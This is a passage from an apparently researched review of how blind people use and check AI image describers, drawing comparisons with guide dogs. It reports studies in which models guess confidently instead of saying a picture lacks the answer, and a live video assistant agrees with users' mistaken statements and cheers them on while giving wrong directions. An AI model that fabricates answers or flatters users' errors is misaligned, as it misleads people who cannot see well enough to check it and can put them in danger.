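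A better study would measure the bond early, then have instructors who don't know those results score the team on a set route several times over the dog's working life. It should count how often the handler follows the dog into a mistake and how often they overrule it when it is right. The mistakes would have to be harmless, such as a wrong turn on a closed course. None of the studies described here does this. Bender and colleagues recommend adding an obstacle course to future research, which would show how well the dog guides. But researchers would learn little about the handler's judgement unless they also recorded what the handler did after each error.

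The New Zealand school in Lloyd's thesis gave handlers their dog for a while before training began, partly so that they could bond, and 90% of the handlers she asked thought this was useful. A school could randomly assign handlers a few days or a few weeks of this time to test whether having more makes them better or worse at catching the dog's mistakes. Affection itself can't be assigned at random, and handlers with more time would also know their dogs better, so the test wouldn't completely separate affection from familiarity.

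## How blind people use AI descriptions and check them

A handler and a guide dog may work together for years, so the handler has time to learn most of the dog's faults. The handler can also feel what the dog is doing through the harness. AI describers are newer and their makers keep changing them, but many blind people already use one every day, often with nothing like a harness to help them judge its answers.

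### Use, harm and confidence

Between July and October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,735 US adults with and without disabilities for the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire*. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, then looked more closely at the 622 respondents who used AI to describe pictures or read text. Of the 290 who were blind or had low vision, 93% used AI to read text, and about three-quarters used it for photos, scenes and details such as what is in a can.

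| | Blind and low-vision users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 290 | 332 |
| Use AI descriptions daily | 51% | 9% |
| Say that an AI mistake hurt them | 61 (21%) | 29 (9%) |

About half of the sighted users had other disabilities, and they reported harm about as often as those with no disability.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users reported more harm because they can't look at the object to check the answer, and because they may use AI more often for financial or medical information. Both reasons are plausible, but heavier use could explain the whole gap. If every description carried the same small risk for everybody, blind users would need to make only about two and a half times as many requests as sighted users to produce these figures. They probably make more than that. If we count a daily user as making 30 requests a month, a weekly user four and everyone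 else one, the ratio is nearly four to one. This is a rough estimate, partly because the published frequencies for sighted users add up to 110%. Still, we can't tell from the survey whether a single description is riskier for a blind person. Comparing blind and sighted people who use AI daily would be fairer, but the survey had only about 30 sighted daily users.

Errors that are hard to detect also affect the figures in opposite ways, because more of them do harm but people can report only the ones they eventually discover. In both cases that Hanuschock and Silverman describe, the user caught the error in time. One person used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and found out by checking with a human that the AI's information was wrong. It would have led to serious filing mistakes. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI answered,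 "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." That person now always confirms such things with a human.

The medicine error was easy to catch because the user could feel a tube, and tubes don't contain tablets. If the label had said to apply the cream once a day and the AI had said twice, the user would have had no reason to doubt the AI.

About 68% of disabled users, a group that includes sighted people with other disabilities, called the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. This may be because people who can't see the errors underestimate how many there are. But blind users also rely on AI to read text much more than sighted users do, and it may be better at that than at other tasks. Hanuschock and Silverman asked for opinions and didn't test the descriptions, so the ratings fit either explanation.

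### Checking without sight

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) is an early detailed account of how blind people check AI descriptions. The researchers interviewed 26 people in the US in September and October 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, and seven had started using Be My AI. The researchers asked each person for three examples from their own use, covering answers they felt confident about and answers they doubted.

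Touch and hearing were often enough to reject a wrong answer. One participant's app described a package as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant felt cellophane like the wrapping on a pack of meat and knew that it was three ears of corn. Another, looking for a lavender dress shirt, heard that the one in their hand was light blue but recognised it as the lavender one by its material. A third could distinguish cans of beans, corn and tomatoes fairly well by shaking them. Smell can help too. With the jars open, it would distinguish dill from oregano, two of the products in Hong and Kacorri's experiment.

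People also compare an answer with what they already know. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it named brands that the bar didn't sell. Others corrected small reading errors almost without noticing, such as a web address ending in "dot corn". But this kind of check can also lead people to doubt a correct description or miss a wrong one. A participant who worked in a school doubted a description of a vending machine in the staff room because they had never come across one in such a room, but a colleague confirmed it was there. Another participant's app read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st instead of January 10th. Both are ordinary dates, so the error did not stand out.

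Many people take another photograph or ask again. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the user has learnt less, because the model may have repeated its mistake. Photographing something else for comparison also helps. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants knew that the products included one can of apricot sparkling water and one of mango. When the app identified both as apricot, the participant could tell that one answer was wrong, though not which.

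Trying a second app is a more independent check than taking another photograph with the same one, but the user may get two different answers and have no way to choose between them. One person photographed a room and got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another. Someone else knew the order of the buttons on their grill well enough to tell that Be My AI had it wrong, but couldn't cross-check with Seeing AI because it was designed to read text and the buttons had symbols.

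Alharbi and colleagues describe a participant who checked an AI's answer by trying it out rather than getting another description. The participant wanted to give family members the extension number of a new work phone, so they had Be My AI read it and then called the number, which reached the school counsellor instead. Trying out the answer worked because a mistake would lead only to a wrong number, but it would be a dangerous way to check a dose of medicine.

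Finally, blind users can get help from sighted people. One participant would ask the driver who picked them up what colour their shirt was, to check the app's answer. Another had their father show them where to point the camera at a utility bill, so that the app could read the amount due without capturing the account number. Privacy is one reason people don't ask for more of this help. In Hanuschock and Silverman's analysis, 60% of users would rather have AI than a human read sensitive information to them, as long as the AI didn't save or share the images. If the images went to a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI. Someone may use AI to keep other people from reading an embarrassing letter, and then can't ask those people to check the answer.

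Several participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study advised newcomers to try the apps on things they already know, or where a mistake wouldn't matter. This is a good way to learn what an app gets wrong, but it prepares people less well for noticing errors in ordinary use.

### Where checking is weakest

Someone who practises with an app in their own kitchen may overestimate how many of its errors they can catch in everyday life. Suppose they photograph 100 things, the app gets ten wrong, and they catch eight of these errors by touch. In everyday life they don't need the app for things they can recognise by touch. They use it for items that feel alike, and they may catch hardly any of its mistakes on those, rather than 80%.

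For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision screen reader users, most of whom used generative AI moderately or often. Participants found AI answers easiest to check when they already knew something about the subject. One caught an error in a measurement because they understood that kind of measurement, even though the system had given no sign of doubt. People who most need an answer, because the subject is unfamiliar to them, are therefore the least able to check it.

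The AI may also be worse at the things people most need help with. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Anders Søgaard, who worked on a University of Copenhagen study of AI describers, says the risk of error is greatest in complex situations. If users also catch a smaller share of the errors in those situations, even more get through. As a made-up example, suppose a model misreads 2% of simple labels and the user catches half of those errors, so 1% get through. If it misreads 10% of complicated forms and the user catches one error in ten, 9% get through. That is nine times the rate for labels, although the model misreads forms only five times as often.

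The people Dey and colleagues interviewed deal with this by going back to other people. They said they were happy to use AI to draft emails or make presentations, but preferred a human for financial, medical and navigation-critical information, even if that meant having to ask. They also said that using AI for small daily requests helped their relationships, because they could save their requests to friends and family for things that needed a person.

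This rule is sensible, but it depends on knowing in advance what is at stake, and Dey and colleagues point out that a user can't always tell. An envelope that feels like junk mail may contain a final demand, and a user who lets AI sort the post has already relied on it for a financial matter. The rule also reflects what people say they do, and Dey and colleagues didn't observe how often anyone broke it. One participant admitted becoming less wary about photographing things like cards because "convenience kind of wins."

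### Tests of whether people notice errors

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early study of this. The researchers observed six blind or visually impaired people using software-written captions of social media pictures, then ran an online experiment with 100 more. The researchers reported that the six trusted the captions a lot. When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they tended to invent details that would reconcile the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong.

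Morris, who had worked on that research, summed up the result in *AI and Accessibility* (2020) as over-trust "even when the output made little sense". But people do post odd pictures, and a reader loses almost nothing by misunderstanding a stranger's joke. It is reasonable to guess at a story that explains a strange caption on such a post, but doing the same with a prescription would be dangerous. The software that produced the captions is also now about a decade old.

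Morris also mentions a 2017 study by Salisbury, Kamar and Morris, in which wrong output from a computer vision system damaged blind users' understanding of a picture so much that human help afterwards couldn't fully correct it. People who have already formed an idea of a scene may fit the helper's answers into it. When it matters, it might therefore be better to ask the human first, or at least to ask for a fresh description before mentioning what the AI said.

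In their experiment with grocery products, Hong and Kacorri also asked their 12 participants how certain they were of each judgement. The table shows the average number of trials per person, out of 30, and the share in which participants felt certain or very certain.

| | App was right | App was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant accepted the answer** | 21.8 (90% certain) | 3.7 (84% certain) |
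| **Participant rejected the answer** | 0.8 (40% certain) | 3.2 (76% certain) |

The app was right 76% of the time, and about 86% of the answers participants accepted were right. Participants missed about half of the errors but rejected hardly any correct answers, so they did far better than if they had rejected answers at random.

Participants' certainty was much less helpful, because they were almost as likely to feel certain when they accepted a wrong answer as when they accepted a right one. A rule such as "ask somebody when you feel unsure" would have caught few of the errors they missed.

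Participants also found the task easier than it was. Afterwards, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors had been hard to identify, but they had no way of counting the ones they missed. The same problem affects what they had told Hong and Kacorri in interviews about the apps they used in daily life. The interviews covered 20 cases of one person using one app. In six of these, the person said they never came across a misrecognition, and in nine they never checked the app's output. Some of these apps may have been very accurate for what their users needed, but someone who never checks would report few errors however accurate the app was.

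The experiment probably made errors harder to notice than they are at home, where people usually know what they bought. But participants also had a reason to look for errors, since that was their task. They had nothing to lose by being wrong, so the experiment can't show how carefully they would have checked a medicine.

### Answers to questions the picture can't answer

When Hong and Kacorri's app had low confidence in a label, it replied "Don't know" and let the user try again. This happened in about eight of each person's 30 trials, and participants usually responded by turning the product to show another side. The app still got about a quarter of its answers wrong, but the "Don't know" replies were useful because users learnt from them that the photograph wasn't good enough.

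*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models would also decline to answer. The researchers, at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments. Of these, 87% used AI for visual help or would consider it, and a common complaint was difficulty verifying its output. They then tested 12 openly available models on a range of tasks.

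For one task they wrote 882 questions and answers about 98 videos that blind people had filmed. Some questions were about the colour, shape, number or location of objects, and others were about items that weren't in the video. For instance, one question was about what was written on a parcel. The correct response was that the video didn't contain enough information to tell, but the model answered "Amazon".

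On this test, seven models answered between 56% and 78% of the descriptive questions correctly, but correctly declined only between 8% and 18% of the unanswerable ones. LLaVA-Video did best on the descriptive questions (78.2%) and worst on the unanswerable ones (7.7%). So a user who learns from experience that a model describes things well may trust it too much when the object is out of frame. When told to express uncertainty, some models improved only a little and others began refusing questions they could have answered.

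"Amazon" is also a good guess because many parcels come from Amazon. A model that guesses like this will often be right, so its user will have fewer chances to discover that it is guessing.

These results come from fairly small, free models from 2024 and 2025. Companies have since released far more capable models, and we can't tell from these scores how often the new ones guess. A more capable model may detect more often that a photograph doesn't show enough. But its guesses may also be more convincing, so the number of errors users miss could fall more slowly than the total.

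### Be My AI in daily life

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the University of Maryland study that Mirchandani reported on in October 2026. The researchers taught 11 blind people several ways to steer Be My AI's answers, such as asking for less detail or explaining what they wanted to do. The participants then used it outside the laboratory for ten days, shared their conversations and pictures, and discussed them in an interview. The laboratory sessions and the ten days of use produced 418 interactions in total.

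In the diaries, participants used a median of ten words per interaction and the system used 160, which makes checking by asking again quite tiring. Of the 363 diary interactions, 286 (79%) were short exchanges in which the user said they got what they needed. But this measures satisfaction, and a user who accepted a wrong answer would have counted the exchange as a success. In the laboratory, one participant told the system that its description had been "helpful" although she hadn't managed to find the door with it.

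Participants caught some errors because the answer was implausible. When the system gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad, one participant "knew it couldn't be that old." Another was told that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was actually $69.99. The system then gave the correct price, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that it may have just repeated the user's suggestion without rechecking the picture. It would be safer not to suggest an answer, as when asking a stranger for directions, and to have the system read out the price digit by digit.

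A few participants accepted wrong answers, mostly about things with complicated layouts, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. These are hard to check by touch because people can't feel where the buttons are on a smooth panel or tell what a knob's settings mean. The researchers could see these errors because they had the pictures. The paper doesn't report how often participants accepted wrong answers, so we can't tell from it what share of Be My AI's mistakes people notice.

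Blind users also often send pictures that don't contain the answer, because they can't see what is in the frame. About 5% of the questions in the diaries remained unanswerable, and roughly another 10% could be answered only after the user sent more photographs. Be My AI sometimes declined to answer, for example by avoiding guesses about distances and telling people who asked for medication advice to see a professional. One participant trusted it more than this record supports, relying on it for packaging because they assumed "the app would not invent information."

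Participants' views on trust were otherwise much like those Dey and colleagues heard. They trusted Be My AI with clothes and food but preferred a sighted person for medication. Several were wary of using it to get around. One wouldn't use it in the street because it would take her attention off her surroundings, and another wanted human help when traffic cones blocked her path. According to its terms, Be My AI isn't a mobility aid, but nearly 10% of the diary interactions included questions about where something was or which way to turn. Most of the diaries came from familiar places and unhurried moments, so they contain little evidence about emergencies or unfamiliar streets.

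### Live guidance

Users have much less time to doubt an answer about live video than one about a photograph, because they are often already walking when the next instruction comes.

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang and colleagues (2025) had eight blind people use ChatGPT's live video mode for tasks indoors and outdoors. Two researchers walked with them and stepped in when necessary. The system agreed with participants' mistaken statements and lost track of routes they had already taken. It also encouraged people ("You're almost there! Keep going!") while giving them wrong directions. When one participant asked about a jar of oregano, it described oregano's usual ingredients instead of reading the label.

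The oregano answer may well have been correct, which makes the habit hard to notice. A wrong direction is easier to detect, but only after the person has walked some distance without arriving. Participants valued the system as an addition to the orientation and mobility skills they already had. The study had eight participants and used a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for than of how common they are now.

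A more recent test shows why users' preferences are a poor substitute for measuring errors. *Audo-Sight* (2026), which presents a describer of the same name for blind users, asked eight legally blind people to imagine being in various surroundings and to compare the describer's guidance with GPT-5's. Participants preferred Audo-Sight in 62% of their responses and GPT-5 in 15%, largely because Audo-Sight was faster. But since they weren't in those surroundings, they couldn't find out whether following the guidance would have worked, and they could have liked a fast answer just as much if it was wrong.

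Researchers can learn more by counting what happens to people who follow the guidance. In August 2026, Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* described early tests of Mobilio, an app that uses AI and a phone's sensors to guide people with beeps. People who used it with a cane travelled faster and hit significantly fewer obstacles than people who used Google Maps with a cane. A collision counts as an error even if the user wouldn't have called the guidance wrong. Mobilio's users also had canes, which let them find many of the obstacles the app missed and avoid walking into them.

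## Ways to help users judge an AI description

Blind users devised most of the checks described so far, and they do the extra work each time, such as taking another photograph, opening a second app or asking a driver about a shirt. Researchers have tried to build some of this checking into the software. Such a feature is useful if it exposes more errors or makes checking less tiring. If it only makes people more suspicious of every answer, they will reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

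### Showing where descriptions disagree

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype that automates the habit of trying several apps. (An MLLM is a language model that also takes pictures as input.) The prototype sends a picture and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into single facts, groups the facts about the same thing, and joins conflicting versions with "or". The user can read the result as one merged description or as a summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they conflict and what only some of them include.

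Running the same model again can produce a different answer because the model chooses its words partly at random. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the merged description of a living room includes a white coffee table with a gold base, but gives three materials for its top.

| Material of the table top | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude | Share of the nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | 3 | 2 | 0 | 56% |
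| Glass | 0 | 0 | 3 | 33% |
| Wood | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

GPT-4o answered "marble" all three times and Claude answered "glass" all three times, so repeating the question to one model would have revealed the disagreement only with Gemini. The percentages also don't measure how likely each answer is to be right, because they depend on how many times each model is run. If Claude were run six more times and answered "glass" each time, glass would lead marble by 60% to 33%.

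The disagreement is still useful, because a user standing next to the table now knows to check its top by touch. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said that if he were holding the bottle, he could feel its shape and would then be biased against the model that got it wrong. Checking the shape is a reasonable start, but a model can get it right and still misread the dose.

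Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 blind or low-vision people and nine difficult pictures, including a map, a blurry photograph and pictures that raised questions of taste. Each person got a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description and summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything false, speculative or a matter of opinion, and then rated how reliable the description seemed. The table leaves out opinions and irrelevant comments.

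| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

In the table, one in eight flags were mistaken with the merged version, compared with more than one in five with a single description, so people weren't simply flagging everything. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, and Chen and colleagues counted the claims people flagged, not the share of errors they caught. The rise from seven to 63 therefore doesn't mean that people were nine times as likely to notice any particular error.

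The drop in the reliability rating is also hard to interpret. Lower trust was appropriate for these pictures, which Chen and colleagues chose because they are difficult for models. The test included no easy pictures, so it didn't measure whether people would still trust a good description. One participant doubted a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models included it.

The developer does most of the extra work and pays for at least ten model runs instead of one. The user has more to listen to than with one description, but less to do than with three apps. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best, while 13 found the full list too much to take in. They would probably not want even the summary for everything, since 14 of the 18 pictures they brought to try were about something where a mistake could be serious, such as health care or the path of a tornado.

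### When the models agree on a mistake

One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything on which all the models agreed. Agreement between models, like agreement between a handler and a dog at a kerb, is reassuring only if they rarely make the same mistake. All three models get the same photograph, so glare on a label can mislead them all. They might also make the same likely guess when the photograph doesn't contain the answer.

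Suppose three models each misread the dose on 100 of 1,000 medicine labels. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about one label. Now suppose instead that glare makes all three read the same wrong number on 50 labels, and that each model's other 50 errors fall independently among the remaining 950.

| Result of comparing the three models | Labels |
|---|---|
| They disagree | 142 |
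| They agree and are right | 808 |
| They agree and are wrong | 50 |

Comparing the three models' descriptions exposes half of any one model's errors. But when the models agree, they are still wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for one model alone. If their errors were independent, that figure would be under 0.2%. A user who hears that three models agree might trust the description as if the error rate were that low.

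Chen and colleagues don't report how often their models agreed on something false, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. They say different images could also produce variations, but their prototype varies only the model, the run and the wording of the question. A second photograph from another angle could remove the glare.

### Exploring a picture by touch

ImageExplorer, an older approach that Jaewook Lee and three colleagues presented in 2022, lets blind people explore a picture by touching a screen instead of only hearing a caption. They can examine the picture piece by piece, in several layers of detail. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), this made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors.

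The extra layers probably work because a false caption can sound plausible until the user learns what else is in the picture. For example, Chen and colleagues mention that blind people recognise an "accordion" in a kitchen scene as a mistake. But the layers expose an error only if they conflict with the caption. If the same software writes the caption and labels the parts, it may repeat its mistake in both. The user also has to do all the exploring, which is fine for a family photograph but slow for a row of tins.

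More scepticism also doesn't help users notice what a description leaves out. Kim and colleagues asked ten blind or low-vision people to learn the shapes of digital 3D models by asking questions, and then copy them in clay. Sighted researchers played the AI, answering from prepared scripts. The answers gave participants a general impression of an object but consistently weren't enough for them to specify a change to it, because participants didn't know about features they hadn't asked about. Similarly, a user has no reason to ask about a warning on a medicine box if the description doesn't mention one.

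### Letting users set how the system answers

The form of an answer affects how easily users can check it. Be My AI often gave positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image", which were little use to people who couldn't see what was in the frame. Participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study preferred positions relative to themselves, their hand or a familiar object. Someone told that a bottle is to the left of their hand can test this by moving the hand. One participant told the system that her next picture would show her touching a bottle, and asked which way she needed to move.

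Another participant, P9, broke questions into smaller parts. She found this time-consuming but called it "the only way" to make sure an answer was completely correct. When she tried to read a long restaurant menu, the system repeatedly left out whole sections. She suggested it should list the sections first and then ask which one she wanted. If the list included desserts but the system didn't read them out, she would know something was missing.

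P10 sometimes asked about a colour more than once, especially with blacks, greys and navies, and gained confidence when the reply stayed the same. But GPT-4o and Claude each gave consistent answers about the coffee table, and at least one of them was wrong.

Shorter answers can save effort but make errors harder to notice. One participant wanted a "hurry button" that would give only an answer like "no stain, it's good to go". That would be a relief after a 160-word description, but it gives the user almost no details that could reveal a mistake. One participant was able to catch the wrong date on a bag of salad because the answer included a year.

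Users do nearly all the extra work of getting a useful description. Be My AI didn't remember their preferences, so they had to repeat them, and most often they asked a question without trying to steer the answer. They used steering techniques in 55% of their diary interactions in familiar environments but only 34% in unfamiliar ones, where they would have had less knowledge to check an answer against. A few conversations became very long, with a median of 10.5 rounds in a group of 24 long exchanges, and some of these didn't succeed.

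The study didn't test whether any of these techniques helped people reject wrong answers. It does show why a general statement of trust is a poor guide to behaviour. One newcomer, P8, said "I don't have a problem trusting AI", but after using her cane to find an exit door, she described learning by trial and error whether the app had been right.

### Stating doubt in words

A description could also include an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. MacLeod and colleagues tried this in their online experiment with captions, using phrases such as "there's a small chance I could be wrong". When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, wording that stressed the chance of error made people more likely to blame the caption than to assume that some detail was missing. But the mismatch had already given people reason to doubt the caption, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that sound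 plausible.

Chen and colleagues point out two problems with extending this method to current AI describers. It requires the model's own confidence score, which developers building on a company's model often can't get. A single score also can't distinguish the reliable parts of a long description, such as "a bar chart", from unreliable ones, such as "the highest price is $284,359".

Expressions of doubt help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In a made-up example, a system gives 100 answers, gets ten wrong, and expresses doubt about 20. If eight of the ten errors are among those 20, then 40% of the doubtful answers are wrong but only 2.5% of the others, and the user can catch most of the errors by checking just the 20. If the doubts fall at random, both groups are wrong about 10% of the time, and the user gains nothing by checking the doubtful ones first.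 A notice on every answer that AI can make mistakes may lower trust, but it doesn't help the user decide which answers to reject.

People use hedges to judge whether a description is reliable. When Chen and colleagues' participants had only a single description, five of the 24 claims they flagged contained hedged language, such as "appears to be". One participant thought a description of a chart was very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", although the chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors. A model that hedges in the wrong places can therefore cast doubt on true claims and make false ones sound certain. Telling a model to express uncertainty doesn't reliably fix this, as the tests of unanswerable questions showed.

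Specific warnings may be more useful than general ones. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment with skin lesions, a warning about rotated or blurred photographs worked better than a general warning, and introductions that only gave examples of confident or unconfident predictions had no reliable effect. But the set of cases people happened to see accounted for much more of the variation in the results than the introduction did. Everyone saw a reliability score with each case, so the experiment didn't test whether such a score helps.

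Ventura and colleagues used a visual display, and a warning that works on a screen might not work for a blind user. A warning such as "I often misread dials in dim light" helps only someone who knows the light is dim. A describer would also have to warn the user when a particular photograph is too dark, and preferably suggest turning on a lamp.

Major commercial products don't yet indicate how reliable each output is, according to a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* covered in *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). Such cues would add little listening time if the system gave them only when there was good reason to doubt the output.

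### Warning about hazards

The same review found that these products lack hazard warnings that interrupt whatever else the system is doing. Without them, even an accurate description can leave the user in danger. For example, OrCam MyEye, a small camera that attaches to glasses, reads text aloud and recognises faces, but *SENSEYE* notes that it doesn't actively warn of physical obstacles. A user could walk towards a low branch while listening to a correct reading of a shop sign.

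Such accidents are common. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* cites a survey of more than 300 people in which 13% reported head injuries at least monthly and 7% reported falling at least that often. Canes do little to prevent these head injuries.

Mobilio, the Harvard navigation app, steers people around obstacles. Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, reports up to 13% faster travel and 41% fewer indoor collisions than with Google Maps. Google Maps gives directions but doesn't look for obstacles, so this is good evidence that obstacle guidance helps. The results don't show how often the app warned people about obstacles that weren't there. Duke University's *Data+: AI-Powered Hazard Detection for the Visually Impaired* (2026) describes another system, still in development, that runs on the user's phone,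 takes video from camera glasses, and warns of obstacles and fast-approaching objects.

False warnings could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose the camera picks up 1,000 objects on a walk, and ten of them are in the user's way. The system warns about nine of the ten, but also about 2% of the other 990, or roughly 20. Fewer than a third of its 29 warnings are correct. If the cane would have found eight of the ten hazards anyway, the user listens to 29 warnings to learn about one or two hazards the cane would have missed. That might still be worthwhile if it prevents a head injury, but many people would turn the warnings off, especially if they masked the sound of traffic.

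A better detector would reduce this problem, but it might tempt people to treat silence as meaning the path is clear. They would then be relying on the system even for hazards it misses. Researchers could measure both effects by counting false alarms and collisions over several weeks of ordinary use. Assistive technology research has often lacked this kind of evidence. Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024), in *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research*, found that researchers hadn't tested most of the working prototypes with people with sight loss, and that many studies didn't report failures.

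### Passing hard cases to a person

An AI describer can also pass a question to a person, as Aira Verify does when a user asks for a human check. But users may never ask for a check on a plausible error, because people often feel sure of wrong answers. The system could instead pass on questions when its confidence is low, but this would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

Disagreement between models could also trigger an offer of human help. In the example with 1,000 medicine labels, a person would need to check only 142, but the 50 errors the models share would still be missed. That may be acceptable for groceries, but for medicine it would be safer to offer human help every time.

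Having a person check the AI's description shifts much of the effort from the user to the interpreter or volunteer, but the user still has to wait and give up some privacy. The system should ask before sending an image to a person, because it could otherwise show a stranger a letter that the user had chosen to read with AI for privacy. If the user refuses or nobody is available, the system should at least identify which part of the answer is in doubt.

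The person's check is also more independent if they read the label before seeing the AI's answer. Aira Verify sends the interpreter the photograph and the AI's answer together, which is probably faster, but an interpreter who has just read "8 mg" may be more likely to see an 8 in a blurry photograph.

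## Does a warm or attentive machine get followed when it is wrong?

Many AI products address users in a friendly, encouraging voice, which could lead people to act on more errors in two ways. Users might check a friendly machine's answers less or give them more weight. Making a model friendly might also make its answers worse, so that even careful users have more errors to catch. Most studies can detect only one of these effects, because researchers either keep the answers the same and watch what people do, or test the model without users.

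### An attentive robot dog

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing how people follow a guide. Eighty undergraduates each worked with a robot dog to find ten cubes hidden in an outdoor area 30 metres square. Five of the cubes carried symbols needed to decipher a two-word code. The student and the robot took turns searching, while a researcher hidden in a nearby building controlled the robot.

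The researchers varied the robot's competence and attentiveness, creating four groups. The competent robot found useful cubes, while the incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise failed or chose a useless one. The attentive robot followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive robot kept its distance and didn't react.

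Each student then did nine puzzles from a standard reasoning test, picking the shape that completed each pattern. The robot stood next to one of four possible answers before the student chose. It was right on four puzzles, including the three easiest, and wrong on the other five. Manor and colleagues counted how often students picked the same wrong answer as the robot.

The effect of attentiveness depended on how competent the robot had been in the search (interaction F = 4.61, p = 0.035). Attentiveness made no clear difference to how often students followed a competent robot when it was wrong. Students with an incompetent robot followed it when it was wrong more often if it had been attentive, though this difference was borderline (p = 0.05). Students with an attentive but incompetent robot followed it about as often as students with a competent robot did. But with about 20 students in each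 group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The students' own accounts of their trust followed the same pattern. The table shows the share who expressed high trust when they discussed it in interviews.

| | Attentive robot | Inattentive robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent robot** | 72% | 68% |
| **Incompetent robot** | 68% | 30% |

The interaction was also much clearer on a trust questionnaire (F = 12.96, p < 0.001) than in the puzzles, so attentiveness seems to have affected students' reported trust more reliably than their behaviour.

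Many students sympathised with the attentive robot's mistakes. One said, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time." Another said it was trying its best. Some handlers excuse a young guide dog in a similar way, but with the robot there is at least some evidence that people in the same group also relied on it more. Manor and colleagues didn't report whether the students who sympathised most also followed it most.

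The attentive behaviour may also have made students think the robot was clever. A robot that dances at useful cubes and lowers its head at useless ones appears able to tell them apart, even if it is bad at finding them. One student said that it "sensed me" and that this showed how sophisticated it was. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect came from the robot seeming kind rather than capable.

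Manor and colleagues also analysed only the five puzzles that the robot got wrong. To judge calibration, we would need to know how often students followed its correct answers. A group that followed fewer wrong answers might also have followed fewer correct ones.

The experiment is weak evidence of how a blind traveller would behave. Manor and colleagues don't report any blind participants, and both tasks depended on sight. Students met the robot in a single short session and got no feedback on their answers. The researchers had also told them that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. The students faced no physical risk, and people might be much less forgiving of a robot that had just walked them into a post.

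### The same answer in a warmer tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested tone more directly in *The Decision to Verify*. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half the participants saw plain answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words, an opening of "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer of more help. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

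When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than the plain one (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing, so someone who would accept half of the plain chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. But the estimate is very uncertain, and the odds could have risen by as little as 8% or almost quadrupled.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise warmth's effect on agreement with wrong answers, but its estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people agree with the chatbot more in general, which would help them when it was right as well as hurt them when it was wrong.

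Warmth also had no significant effect on whether participants checked answers elsewhere. Checking seems to have been mostly a personal habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. If warmth affected people's judgement, it may have changed how they weighed evidence rather than whether they looked for it. Nor did warmth significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some participants would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

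The comparison may understate the effect of tone, because participants rated even the plain chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the friendly one. Yazan and colleagues don't report any blind participants. Screen readers usually read emojis out by name, so warmth expressed through emojis would also make an answer take longer for a blind user to hear.

### Other evidence on human-likeness

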